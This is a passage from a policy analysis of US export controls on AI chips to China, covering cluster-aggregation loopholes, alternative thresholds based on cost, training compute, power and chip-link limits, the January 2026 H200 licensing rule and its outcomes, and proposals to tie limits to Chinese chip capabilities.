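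*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, published by the data-centre services company Introl, repeats the claim that a network linking 40 Chinese cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That is believable for jobs that rarely exchange data, but unless the operators say what they ran, the figure can't show how well the network would train one large model. Training one model across the sites would also require compatible chips. Cunningham notes that Chinese manufacturers use different software, links and number formats from one another, and that there is little public evidence of anyone training a single model across several makers' chips.

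Linking sites lets a company combine the chips it already has in different places, but doesn't add any. It therefore helps most where power or space is scarce, whereas China's main shortage is chips.

### When aggregation defeats a threshold

Aggregation works best when the job has a fixed size and permitted chips are plentiful. Both conditions held for the H20. A few thousand H20s could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 within months, and Nvidia made about a million in 2024. The performance density limit, the rule meant to address aggregation, could make such a cluster more expensive but did not limit its size.

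Serving users is the easiest task for a cluster of weaker chips, because separate copies of a model need to exchange little or no data. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so using the weaker chip adds little to the cost of serving users. The B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic performance per dollar, before accounting for any difference in utilisation.

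Even that penalty would rarely stop a determined buyer from completing one large training run. Cunningham estimates that 27,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3 in 90 days. At Epoch AI's assumed price, those chips would cost $540 million, which a large Chinese company or the government could afford.

Chip supply becomes the limit when many companies want such clusters at once, or when they try to keep up with the largest American ones. At the recent pace, matching the world's largest data centre requires 3.3 times as much computing power at one site each year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.9 times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, and many of them will be slower than those made in 2025. The shortage comes mostly from the separate controls on HBM and on the machines that make advanced chips, which limit China's chip production, and not from the per-chip threshold.

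## Proposals to measure clusters, cost or training runs instead

If many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones, a rule could measure the whole system instead of each chip. But a chip's speed is fixed before it ships, and the buyer builds clusters and trains models afterward. Every alternative to the chip threshold therefore requires someone who can observe what the buyer does.

### Clusters

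The United States has had a cluster measure alongside its chip threshold since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That volume is 6,400 square feet of floor multiplied by a rack height of 6.5 feet, and it may include adjacent floors and the empty space between racks. The government used this rule against the H20 in April 2025.

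Dividing each limit by a chip's peak speed gives the number of chips that reach it. An H100 server module does 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its matrix units, so about 1,500 of them make a supercomputer. (The earlier figure of 2,000 was for the slower plug-in card.)

| Speed counted | H100s needed | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1,500 | 100,000 |
| 32-bit, full precision | 3,000 | 4,500 |
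| 32-bit, shortened TF32 format | 400 | 2,700 |

The supercomputer definition does not mention TF32, and the number of H100s needed to meet it differs more than sevenfold depending on whether TF32 counts. If it does, 50 ordinary eight-chip servers are enough. Senior officials said in 2022, however, that they wanted to target only China's most advanced systems, according to *What's a supercomputer?*, a Reuters report from that October.

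The 64-bit test is a poor guide to AI capability because AI companies train and run their models at 16 bits or fewer. An H100 is as fast as 67 H20s at 64 bits, but only 6.7 at 16 bits. A chipmaker can remove nearly all of a chip's 64-bit speed without making it worse for AI, as Nvidia did with the H800. The 64-bit limit makes sense for weapons simulations, which is also why adjusted peak performance, the older measure for whole computers, counts only 64-bit arithmetic. Only the 32-bit test restricted the H20.

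A builder can also get around the volume limit by spacing the racks further apart. Even if TF32 counts, 10,000 H20s spread evenly over a modest warehouse of about 24,000 square feet would stay just under 200 petaflops in any 6,400 square feet. Optical fibre easily covers the extra distance. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that computers joined through the internet over long distances were not supercomputers, but it did not say how it would treat two neighbouring buildings with a fast private link.

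A more basic problem is that exporters see individual orders, not whole clusters. One company warned BIS that a Chinese operator could install a system below the limit and quietly upgrade it later with parts from other suppliers. The company asked for a published list of supercomputer sites. BIS replied that it would keep adding such operators to its list of restricted buyers, and that it did not expect sellers to collect a statement from every computer user in China. The rule can therefore stop a single conspicuous order, but a buyer who spreads purchases over time and across several suppliers has a good chance of evading it.

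President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a network-speed threshold in place of the supercomputer definition's limit on physical volume. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it required cloud companies to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. At 16 bits, that is about 101,000 H100s. An operator could not have avoided the requirement by spacing out the racks, but might have done so by dividing the chips between sites with slower connections. Cloud companies can report this information because they know how their machines are connected. The US government can require such reports from companies in the United States, but it has no comparable power over a data centre in Inner Mongolia. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

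### Cost

The Institute for Progress has argued that performance per dollar matters more than the speed of each chip when buyers can network chips in similar ways. The calculation is simple:

Performance per dollar = performance ÷ price

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Burga, 2025) prices 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. The H20 sold for around $12,000.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
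| Price | $25,000 | $12,000 |
| TPP per dollar | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Memory bandwidth per $1,000 (gigabytes per second) | 134 | 333 |

A cost measure is attractive because money limits how much computing power a buyer can assemble. A budget of $250 million buys 10,000 H100s with a combined TPP of 158 million, or about 20,800 H20s with 49 million. Cutting a chip into four does not get around the measure if each quarter sells for a quarter of the price. Regulators still have to decide which kind of performance to count, because the H100 provides 3.2 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the H20 but the H20 provides 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar.

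Prices also change for reasons unrelated to the chip itself. If Nvidia cut the H20's price by 20%, the H100's advantage in arithmetic per dollar would fall from 3.2 times to 2.6. The advantage would fall to 1.6 times if the Chinese government paid half the H20's price, or if a shortage doubled the price of the H100.

This makes performance per dollar a bad legal limit. If BIS required a licence for chips that offered more than 0.25 TPP per dollar, the H20 would not need one, but neither would an H100 sold for $63,300. Nvidia could comply by charging more, then return the money through free software or discounts on other products. To work out the real price, an official would need to see all of Nvidia's dealings with the buyer.

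Performance density was a partial substitute for measuring cost, because an official can measure a die once and doesn't need to check invoices. But silicon accounts for so little of an AI chip's price that density tracked the maker's costs much better than the buyer's.

Electricity matters less than the price of the chips. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 10,000 H100s takes about 66,800 H20s, which cost $550 million more to buy. By the earlier power figures, the H20s draw 52 megawatts more, which adds about $36 million a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Performance per dollar is most useful for deciding where to set a threshold or whether to approve a sale, which is how the Institute for Progress used it.

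### Training runs

The European Union regulates AI developers partly by the size of their training runs. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

A developer can calculate the total operations in a training run from the hardware used and the running time, or by multiplying the operations needed for each token by the number of tokens. The second method gave the earlier figure for DeepSeek-V3, a little over a third of the EU limit. The two methods should roughly agree, so an inspector can use one to check the other.

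A customs officer inspecting a shipment of chips does not know how much computation they will perform in training. Ten thousand H20s at 40% utilisation would take about 196 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, but the same chips might spend five years answering customers' questions and never train a model. Training compute can work in an export rule when the exporter developed the model and so knows how much was used. The Bureau of Industry and Security used it this way for exports of model weights in the Diffusion Rule.

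The number of training operations tracks capability better than chip speed does, but still not closely. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored close to Grok 4, used less than half the number of operations set as the EU limit. *Hardware-Level Governance* lists other gaps, including distillation, fine-tuning and splitting a run so that no single reporting party sees all of it.

There are reasonable arguments for both raising and lowering the EU limit. The compute used for leading models has grown 350-million-fold in 13 years, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising the limit to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically, which would keep the law focused on the largest developers. But CNAS (2024) points out that the hardware needed for a given dangerous capability falls as chips and algorithms improve, so the limit should come down if the law is meant to catch a fixed level of danger.

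Regulators also rely on developers to report their own totals. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe a check they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify a sample of the jobs by rerunning parts of them, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

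A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs 7 million of them at 40% of 16-bit peak speed, so the operator would have to account for about two-thirds of the site's chip-hours to rule out such a run. An operator hiding a run might exceed 40%. At full speed the run needs only 2.8 million chip-hours, and the operator would have to account for 87%. Inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained hours at different sites, in case a developer had split one run across them.

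Other checks need less access to the developer's code. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, according to *Hardware-Level Governance*, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tamper-evident taps that record random samples of the data moving through a cluster. Taps between servers are easier to fit than taps on the chips' own links, but they capture less of the data. The H100 already contains counters that record its operations. Developing such counters into meters that an owner cannot falsify would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and putting them into enough chips would take another four years.

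### Electrical power

Power is the easiest of these quantities to observe from outside. Electricity companies meter it, and infrared satellites can detect a data centre's heat. Epoch AI used the cooling units visible in satellite images for its estimate of Huawei's site at Horinger.

Converting megawatts into computing power is much harder. On the figures used earlier, ten megawatts can run H100s with a total TPP of about 122 million, Ascend 910Cs with 83 million or H20s with 24 million, so the observer has to know which chips are inside. Even for Horinger, where Epoch AI had sales data, the top of the estimated range was almost four times the bottom. A power limit would also reward the operator for getting the most efficient chips, which are mostly the ones under export control.

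A power meter also doesn't show what the chips are doing. Climate simulations draw high, steady power, as AI training does, and *Hardware-Level Governance* found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Small training runs are easy to miss. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. CSIS suggests that China could hide far larger clusters at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near big dams, where heavy power use is normal.

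The US government cannot cap the electricity that a Chinese company uses in China, so a limit on power use cannot replace an export threshold. Measuring power use is better suited to finding undeclared data centres or checking compliance with an agreement that both governments have signed.

### Hardware that limits links between chips

Another approach would leave each chip fast but limit how many can work together. Kulp and colleagues at RAND explored this idea in a January 2024 working paper. Its subtitle, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions to "exempt" chips from the 3A090 controls. With such an exemption, a maker could sell a powerful chip more freely if the hardware prevented the uses that worried the government.

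*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit how many chips can work together. In a "fixed set", the factory groups chips so that they can exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. With an "adjustable cap", each chip checks the cryptographic identity of every chip it communicates with, and can communicate with only a limited number of them. Only an authorised body can change that limit. The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters fail regularly, and the owner needs a secure way to replace them.

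Scher and Thiergart propose a version for chips already in use, with special network equipment around pods of 128 H100s. Their figures come from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When many pods train it together, each has to send and receive about 812 gigabytes of corrections to the model's weights every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is about 1.5 million times the rate for a pod that only serves users, which handles text and needs about 85 kilobytes per second.

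They then allow for better training methods by assuming that pods could exchange a hundredth of the data a hundred times less often. Training would still need 13.1 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would leave room for the text and make training about a hundred times slower. Loading the model into a pod would also take 75 days, so they add a switch that briefly allows fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors and security cameras would monitor the switch. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure to block radio signals, since a link no faster than a 5G phone's could be enough for training.

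This revives the theory behind the October 2022 interconnect limit, which mainly slowed the links inside a server. Scher and Thiergart's limit does not restrict links inside a pod, but its cap on links outside the pod is 4.8 million times lower than the 2022 limit. A pod of 128 H100s working alone at 40% utilisation would need more than two years to match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

The limit depends heavily on training methods not improving much further. Another hundredfold cut in traffic would reduce the requirement to 131 kilobytes per second, almost exactly what the limit allows. *SPICE* (November 2026) describes work on reducing traffic, with training runs in which each copy of a model sends only some of its weights to four changing partners, over links capped at between 1 and 10 gigabits per second. Those caps are still at least a thousand times higher than Scher and Thiergart's,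 and the larger of the two models had only 551 million weights.

Reinforcement learning exposes a more immediate weakness. Pods can generate practice answers within the limit because only text has to leave them, and a central cluster can then train on those answers. The limit also would not stop a company from running many copies of a finished model.

Owners could also attack the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry the averaged corrections between pods, so owners would not have to break every chip. They might also route data through a server's ordinary processor. Network equipment detects only its immediate neighbours, so it is hard to determine the size of the whole cluster from any one device.

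Burga would make such features a condition of easier exports. He proposed cutting the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance for buyers in less trusted countries from 1,700 H100s a year to 200, but keeping the higher figure for chips with certified security features. These could include fixed sets, restricted links or location checks. He excluded China and Russia because a determined government might defeat any such mechanism. The exclusion is sensible, but it limits the proposal to smuggling through third countries, so it cannot replace the threshold for China. Chinese buyers might refuse the chips anyway, given how their regulators reacted to alleged security risks in the H20.

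Little of this hardware is ready. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) cites a finding that enforcement mechanisms are still largely policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. The paper suggests slowing a chip by degrees when necessary, whereas export controls limit the whole chip permanently.

### How the measures compare

The measures that track capability most closely need access to the buyer's data centre or records. The US government can get that access at home and can bargain for it in friendly countries. In China, the main target of the chip threshold, it would need the Chinese government's agreement, so these measures are weakest there. The scores below are judgements based on the evidence in this section and earlier ones. "Redesign" includes rearranging a cluster or a contract as well as changing a chip.

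| Measure | Closeness to capability | Ease of checking | Resistance to redesign | Need for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-chip TPP and density | Low to medium | High, from a data sheet | Low | High |
| Supercomputer definition | Low at 64 bits, medium at 32 | Low after delivery | Low, because racks can be spread out | Medium |
| Cluster speed and networking | Medium | Medium for cloud companies, low abroad | Medium | High |
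| Performance per dollar | Medium | Low, because real prices are private | Low, because sellers set prices | High |
| Training compute | Medium to high | Medium with a developer's records, very low at the border | Medium | High |
| Electrical power | Low | High for a site's size, low for its use | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on links between chips | Medium for training, low for serving | Medium with inspections | Medium, if the hardware resists tampering | Medium to high |

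## The January 2026 rule for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into regulation on January 15. The rule combined a limit on each chip with a limit on how many chips China could buy. The Diffusion Rule had never set a quantity limit for China.

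Exporters still need a licence for these chips, because BIS left the thresholds in 3A090 alone. It changed how officials decide on applications. They had presumed that they would refuse, and they now consider each case individually if the chip meets two conditions:

- Its TPP is below 21,000.
- Its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

Both conditions must hold. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* summarises the rule with "or" where the regulation has "and". If one condition were enough, Nvidia could apply to sell a chip of any arithmetic speed, as long as it used the slower memory found in gaming cards.

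| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The MI325X's TPP is 0.4% below the ceiling, so BIS probably chose that ceiling to let the chip through. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP and 20% more memory bandwidth than the H20, which Nvidia could already sell to China with a licence. McGuire says the rule allows chips 13 times more powerful than before, apparently comparing the new TPP ceiling of 21,000 with the old limit of 1,600.

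### Half of American sales

For each product, exports to China may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States for use there. The regulation counts both sides in TPP, which for a single model comes to the same thing as counting chips. It adds up American shipments from the product's launch to the date of the licence application:

Allowance for China = 0.5 × all American shipments of that product to date

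Nvidia and AMD don't publish sales in this detail, so outsiders calculating the H200's allowance have to estimate how many Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) were H200s and how many stayed in the United States. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) both start from Epoch AI's figure of 4.3 million Hoppers sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

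| Estimate | H200s sold to American customers | Allowance for China |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 2 million | 1 million |
| CNAS | 1.7 million (85% of 2 million) | 850,000 |
| IFP | 1.6 million (75% of 2.1 million) | 787,500 |

The allowance will probably grow very little. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, projected an initial increase of 150,000 chips a quarter, but that figure was based on 2024 production. According to IFP, Nvidia sold only 23,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025, because customers had switched to newer chips. Even if all of those had been H200s sold to American customers, they would have added fewer than 12,000 chips to China's allowance.

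The total for all products is less certain. CNAS adds the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s for the MI325X, which brings its estimate to 890,000. If BIS also approved the H100 and every other chip under the ceiling, the total would be 2.3 million. CNAS thought this unlikely because a separate 25% tariff, which gives the government its share of the revenue, covers only two of the eligible chips, the H200 and the MI325X.

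### Checking the chips, the sales and the customers

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth stated in the application. This is an improvement in measurement over earlier rules, which relied on the maker's own data sheet. The testing requirement also brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government can charge the tariff before they go on to China.

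The rule requires the laboratory to measure interconnect bandwidth but doesn't limit it. This leaves a small gap in the limit on memory bandwidth. If a chip reaches some of its memory over an interconnect, and the maker counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, the rule excludes it from total memory bandwidth.

To check the sales ratio, which a laboratory can't test, BIS depends on the exporter's records of how many chips went to American customers and whether those customers installed them in the United States. The exporter must also certify that sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or take factory capacity from American users. McGuire thinks exporters will struggle to certify this credibly, but that the Commerce Department will find it just as hard to prove that a certification was knowingly false.

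The customer checks are even weaker. Chinese buyers must describe how they will secure the chips and screen their own customers, and the exporter must list planned remote users from China and seven other countries. IAPS points out that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips arrive. BIS could refuse later sales, but a company that has already received hundreds of thousands of chips may not need more.

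### How much computing power China could gain

McGuire estimated that a million H200s would raise the AI computing power China installed in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying only on Chinese chips. This implies Chinese factories would supply the equivalent of about 400,000 H200s that year. CNAS averaged two forecasts of Huawei's production and got nearly the same number, 390,000.

Epoch AI's later forecast for Huawei was equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. A million H200s would add about 114% to that total. The 250% figure also excludes smuggled chips and any H20s China might still import. McGuire was right that the permitted quantity was very large, but the 250% figure depends heavily on a forecast that may have been less than half the true number.

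He worried more about the precedent. He estimated that if BIS applied the same formula to the GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, China could buy 2.5 million of them in 2027. That would increase the computing power it installed that year by more than 1,000%. If each GB300 is counted as one B300, they would have the TPP of nearly nine million H200s, about ten times the H200 allowance. IAPS found no law that would stop BIS from extending the policy to Blackwell.

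### The cost in American production

IFP argues that making an H200 for China can cost the United States more computing power than China gains. The H200 and B200 use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, and memory makers had sold out their 2026 production. An H200 needs six stacks of memory and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s could have gone into 75,000 B200s. Multiplying by the TPP of each chip gives the loss:

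(75,000 × 36,000) ÷ (100,000 × 15,824) = 1.7

American customers would therefore have to wait for 1.7 units of arithmetic speed for every unit China received. IFP describes this as a maximum because the estimate assumes that memory makers can't increase their output at all. In March 2026 Nvidia reportedly moved factory capacity from the H200 to its next generation, Vera Rubin, to meet American demand, which is some direct evidence of the trade-off.

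The argument applies only to newly made chips. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, enough to fill most of China's allowance. IFP found only weak evidence that selling them would deprive American customers of chips. Nvidia made another 250,000 for China by early March. Taken literally, the promise about factory capacity should have stopped Nvidia from exporting most of those newer chips, regardless of the sales ratio.

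### The case for the sales

BIS justified the rule as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. It said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, a much looser aim than in 2022, when officials sought the largest possible lead. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* summarises the administration's broader argument that restrictions had let Chinese competitors gain ground and that American chips should remain at the centre of the world's AI infrastructure.

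Some outside analysts agreed with the decision. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argued that the ban had given Beijing what it wanted, which was for Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even if they were worse. It also noted that the H200 belonged to a generation released in 2022. Hsu thought, in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, that denying individual chips no longer mattered as much as data centres, electricity and the speed of deployment.

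ITIF turned out to be right about Beijing's preferences, but that made it harder for the sales to achieve their purpose. A government determined to avoid dependence on American chips could refuse them.

### What reached China in 2026

By January, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, at around $27,000 each. But customs officials in China had reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter the country, and the Chinese government told companies to buy them only when necessary.

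By May, the US government had licensed sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. If so, the individual reviews may have been less demanding than the rule's long list of conditions suggests.

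Deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). That month Chinese officials told companies they could import limited numbers for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips to run finished models. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences were understood to allow up to 100,000 chips per company, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that these chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

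By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Scarcity had raised the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server to more than six million yuan, three times the price a year earlier, so weak demand does not explain why the chips were in storage.

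On November 17 Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and had since stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. That is hard to reconcile with 600,000 in Hong Kong, unless Nvidia sold many of them in earlier quarters or had not yet recorded them as sales.

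Even if all 89,000 went into service, they would add only 10% to 22% to the computing power China gets from domestic chips in 2026, depending on which forecast of Chinese production is right. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips exported to warehouses there should count towards the 50% limit. The stored chips would already have used up most of that limit while adding almost nothing to Chinese companies' computing power.

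Later rules left the January terms in place. In May BIS confirmed its existing policy that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed licences. Morrison Foerster lists the changes made by the November rule on remote access, and none alters the two ceilings or the sales ratio.

### The ceiling and the ratio together

Each limit restricts exports that the other would allow. With only a ceiling, BIS could have licensed all two million H200s that Chinese companies ordered. The formula would already have applied to Blackwell if the rule had set only a ratio.

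The ratio is also the best safeguard so far against chips redesigned to get around export limits. If Nvidia makes a chip only for China, the chip has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore couldn't design another chip like the H20 to fit between the old thresholds and the new ceiling.

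Nvidia could still sell weaker chips that the ratio doesn't count. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits and are worth over $35 billion at list prices. That total is nearly 15 times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October.

The rule does not limit how many chips each buyer can purchase, so one company could still combine many H200s within the allowance. A company that put 100,000 H200s into one cluster could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation, more than four times the estimate for GPT-5.

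The ratio also depends on how many of each chip American customers bought, which is a poor guide to the chip's capability. The MI325X has 32% more TPP and 25% more memory bandwidth than the H200, but IFP puts the MI325X's allowance at just 29,600 chips because AMD sold few of them.

If the ceiling stays at 21,000, the combined limit should tighten over time. CNAS notes that American computing power has been growing about threefold a year. If that continues, the computing power of a fixed stock of H200s, relative to the American total, will fall to a ninth of its current level in two years. But CNAS also describes the rule as a statement of current policy that officials can change or exceed, and chip makers will want permission to sell newer products.

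Each newly approved product would bring its own allowance without reducing the older ones. If BIS made every product eligible, China could own American chips with half the computing power of all those sold to customers in the United States, on top of Chinese chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, China had only about a fifth as much AI supercomputer capacity as the United States in early 2025. A single ratio covering all AI chips, measured in total TPP, would make officials choose China's overall share directly, whereas under the January rule that share depends on how many products they approve.

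## How often the thresholds changed, and proposals to tie them to Chinese chips

The H200 rule was the seventh major change to the chip controls since October 2022, and there were two more by November 2026. Critics take these frequent changes as proof that a per-chip threshold goes out of date almost as soon as BIS writes it. The table lists the changes, what prompted each one, and the TPP of the best chip on sale at the time.

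| Date | Change | Trigger | Months since last change | Best chip's TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits, on TPP and interconnect | New policy | – | 15,824 (H100) |
| October 2023 | Interconnect condition dropped, density limits added | Redesigned chips (A800, H800) | 12 | 15,824 (H100) |
| December 2024 | Limit on high-bandwidth memory | Foreign memory in Chinese chips | 14 | 36,000 (B200) |
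| January 2025 | Worldwide licences and quotas | Diversion through other countries | 1 | 36,000 (B200) |
| April 2025 | Memory and input-output limits, set by letter | Redesigned chip (H20) and its use in large clusters | 3 | 36,000 (B200) |
| May 2025 | Quotas not enforced | Change of policy | 1 | 36,000 (B200) |
| July 2025 | H20 licences promised | Change of policy | 2 | 36,000 (B200) |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 | Change of policy | 6 | 56,000 (B300) |
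| May 2026 | Licence requirement confirmed for Chinese subsidiaries abroad | Sales outside China | 4 | 56,000 (B300) |
| November 2026 | Limit on remote access, licences for five more countries | Rented chips and diversion | 6 | At least 56,000 |

Nine changes in 49 months averages about one every five and a half months. That pace is hard on companies that plan chips years ahead. Morrison Foerster describes the trend as a steady expansion of controls, "albeit in fits and starts".

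But faster hardware did not force any of these changes. The best chip's TPP rose 3.5-fold between October 2022 and January 2026, while BIS kept its limit at 4,800. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit speed grows about 62% a year, which implies a 4.8-fold rise over the same period. In the 1990s, by contrast, the government repeatedly raised its computer limit to keep up with the machines on the market.

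Redesigned chips prompted two of the nine changes. Four dealt with memory parts, third countries, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power, none of which a limit on chip speed can cover. The other three came from a new administration that wanted to allow more sales. If BIS had set separate limits on arithmetic and memory bandwidth from the start, they would have covered both the H800 and the H20, so the original choice of threshold accounts for at most two of the nine changes.

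### Holding a level or keeping a lead

A limit meant to hold Chinese companies at roughly the level of the A100 can stay at 4,800 indefinitely. If chips improve at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a limit meant to keep those companies 18 months behind would have to rise by 62% a year, staying at a little under half the speed of the best chip.

In AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), Phillips-Robins and Tan write that before 2022, American officials usually aimed for a fixed lead of one or two generations. The first Trump administration's 2018 limits on sales to Chinese chip makers, for example, covered only some of the newest manufacturing equipment. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, rejected this "sliding scale" and said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced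 chips. A government with that aim has no reason to raise its limit.

The second Trump administration partly returned to the older approach. It reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best. The January 2026 ceiling of 21,000 is 38% of the B300's TPP, equivalent to a lag of about two years. If BIS had raised its original limit of 4,800 by 62% a year, the limit would have reached about 23,000 by that January, close to the ceiling BIS chose. Relative to the best chip of the day, the new ceiling was about as strict as the 2022 processing limit, which was 30% of the H100's TPP.

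The match is less close than it appears because the 2022 rule also allowed much faster chips if their links were slow enough, and because the B300's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the 2026 ceiling is 56% of the B300's speed.

Neither kind of limit holds AI capability constant. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, BIS would have had to cut the 4,800 limit to about 59 by late 2026 to offset four years of progress, and many new laptops exceed 59.

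### Ordinary processors reach the limit

A fixed limit still needs updating as ordinary products reach it. CSET analysed more than 900 AI chip products and found a few CPUs above the 2023 thresholds. Tesla's D1, which CSET groups with the CPUs, and three of Tachyum's Prodigy processors might need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server processors might need advance notice.

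CPUs used to leave AI arithmetic to separate chips, but moving data between the two takes time and writing software for both is harder, so designers have added matrix units to the CPU itself. CSET found that most of the affected processors reached volume production only in 2024, and expected more to cross the thresholds as manufacturing improved.

The rule is also harder to apply to CPUs, whose makers seldom publish the speed that TPP uses. An exporter has to calculate it:

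TPP = operations per core per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second ÷ 1 trillion × bit length

CSET pointed out that BIS had not said which clock speed to use when calculating a chip's TPP. For example, a 64-core processor whose cores each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle has a TPP of about 1,990 at a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, and about 3,040 at a temporary boost speed of 2.9 billion. If the processor has 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, it can be exported freely under the first figure but requires notice under the second.

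BIS probably never meant to control CPUs, since it left them out of its list of examples. CSET expected American makers to respond by disabling the matrix units on processors for China, and warned that Chinese customers might switch to domestic CPUs anyway. Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. But if CPUs were exempt, a Chinese company could use them to answer users' questions and free its better chips for training.

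### Letting Chinese chips set the limit

In an August 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed what he called a rolling technical threshold (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). It would let American companies sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best China could make in commercial quantities. Each year, BIS would use an assessment by the intelligence agencies to update the limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect and memory bandwidth.

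Goodman and colleagues used similar reasoning for the lower bound they proposed in 1995, arguing that denying a country something it can already make achieves little. Moolenaar also wanted to keep Chinese customers dependent on American hardware. To prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips", he added a cap on China's total computing power at 10% of the American total, counting both imports and domestic production.

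In April 2026 he introduced the *SCALE Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress, which made both limits more precise. No exported chip could exceed 110% of the performance of the best qualifying Chinese chip. To qualify, a chip would have to be designed by a Chinese company and made in a factory in China, and output of that chip alone would have to be enough to meet at least 25% of demand in China and the other listed countries. If no chip qualified, the government would have to deny every application.

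The bill also halved the cap on total computing power to 5%. Officials would presume denial for any sale that took China and the other listed countries above that share, counting chips their companies rent abroad. They could therefore refuse a licence even for a chip within the 110% limit.

Phillips-Robins and Tan published their version the same month. They took the administration's wish to export as given and looked for terms that would preserve most of the American lead.

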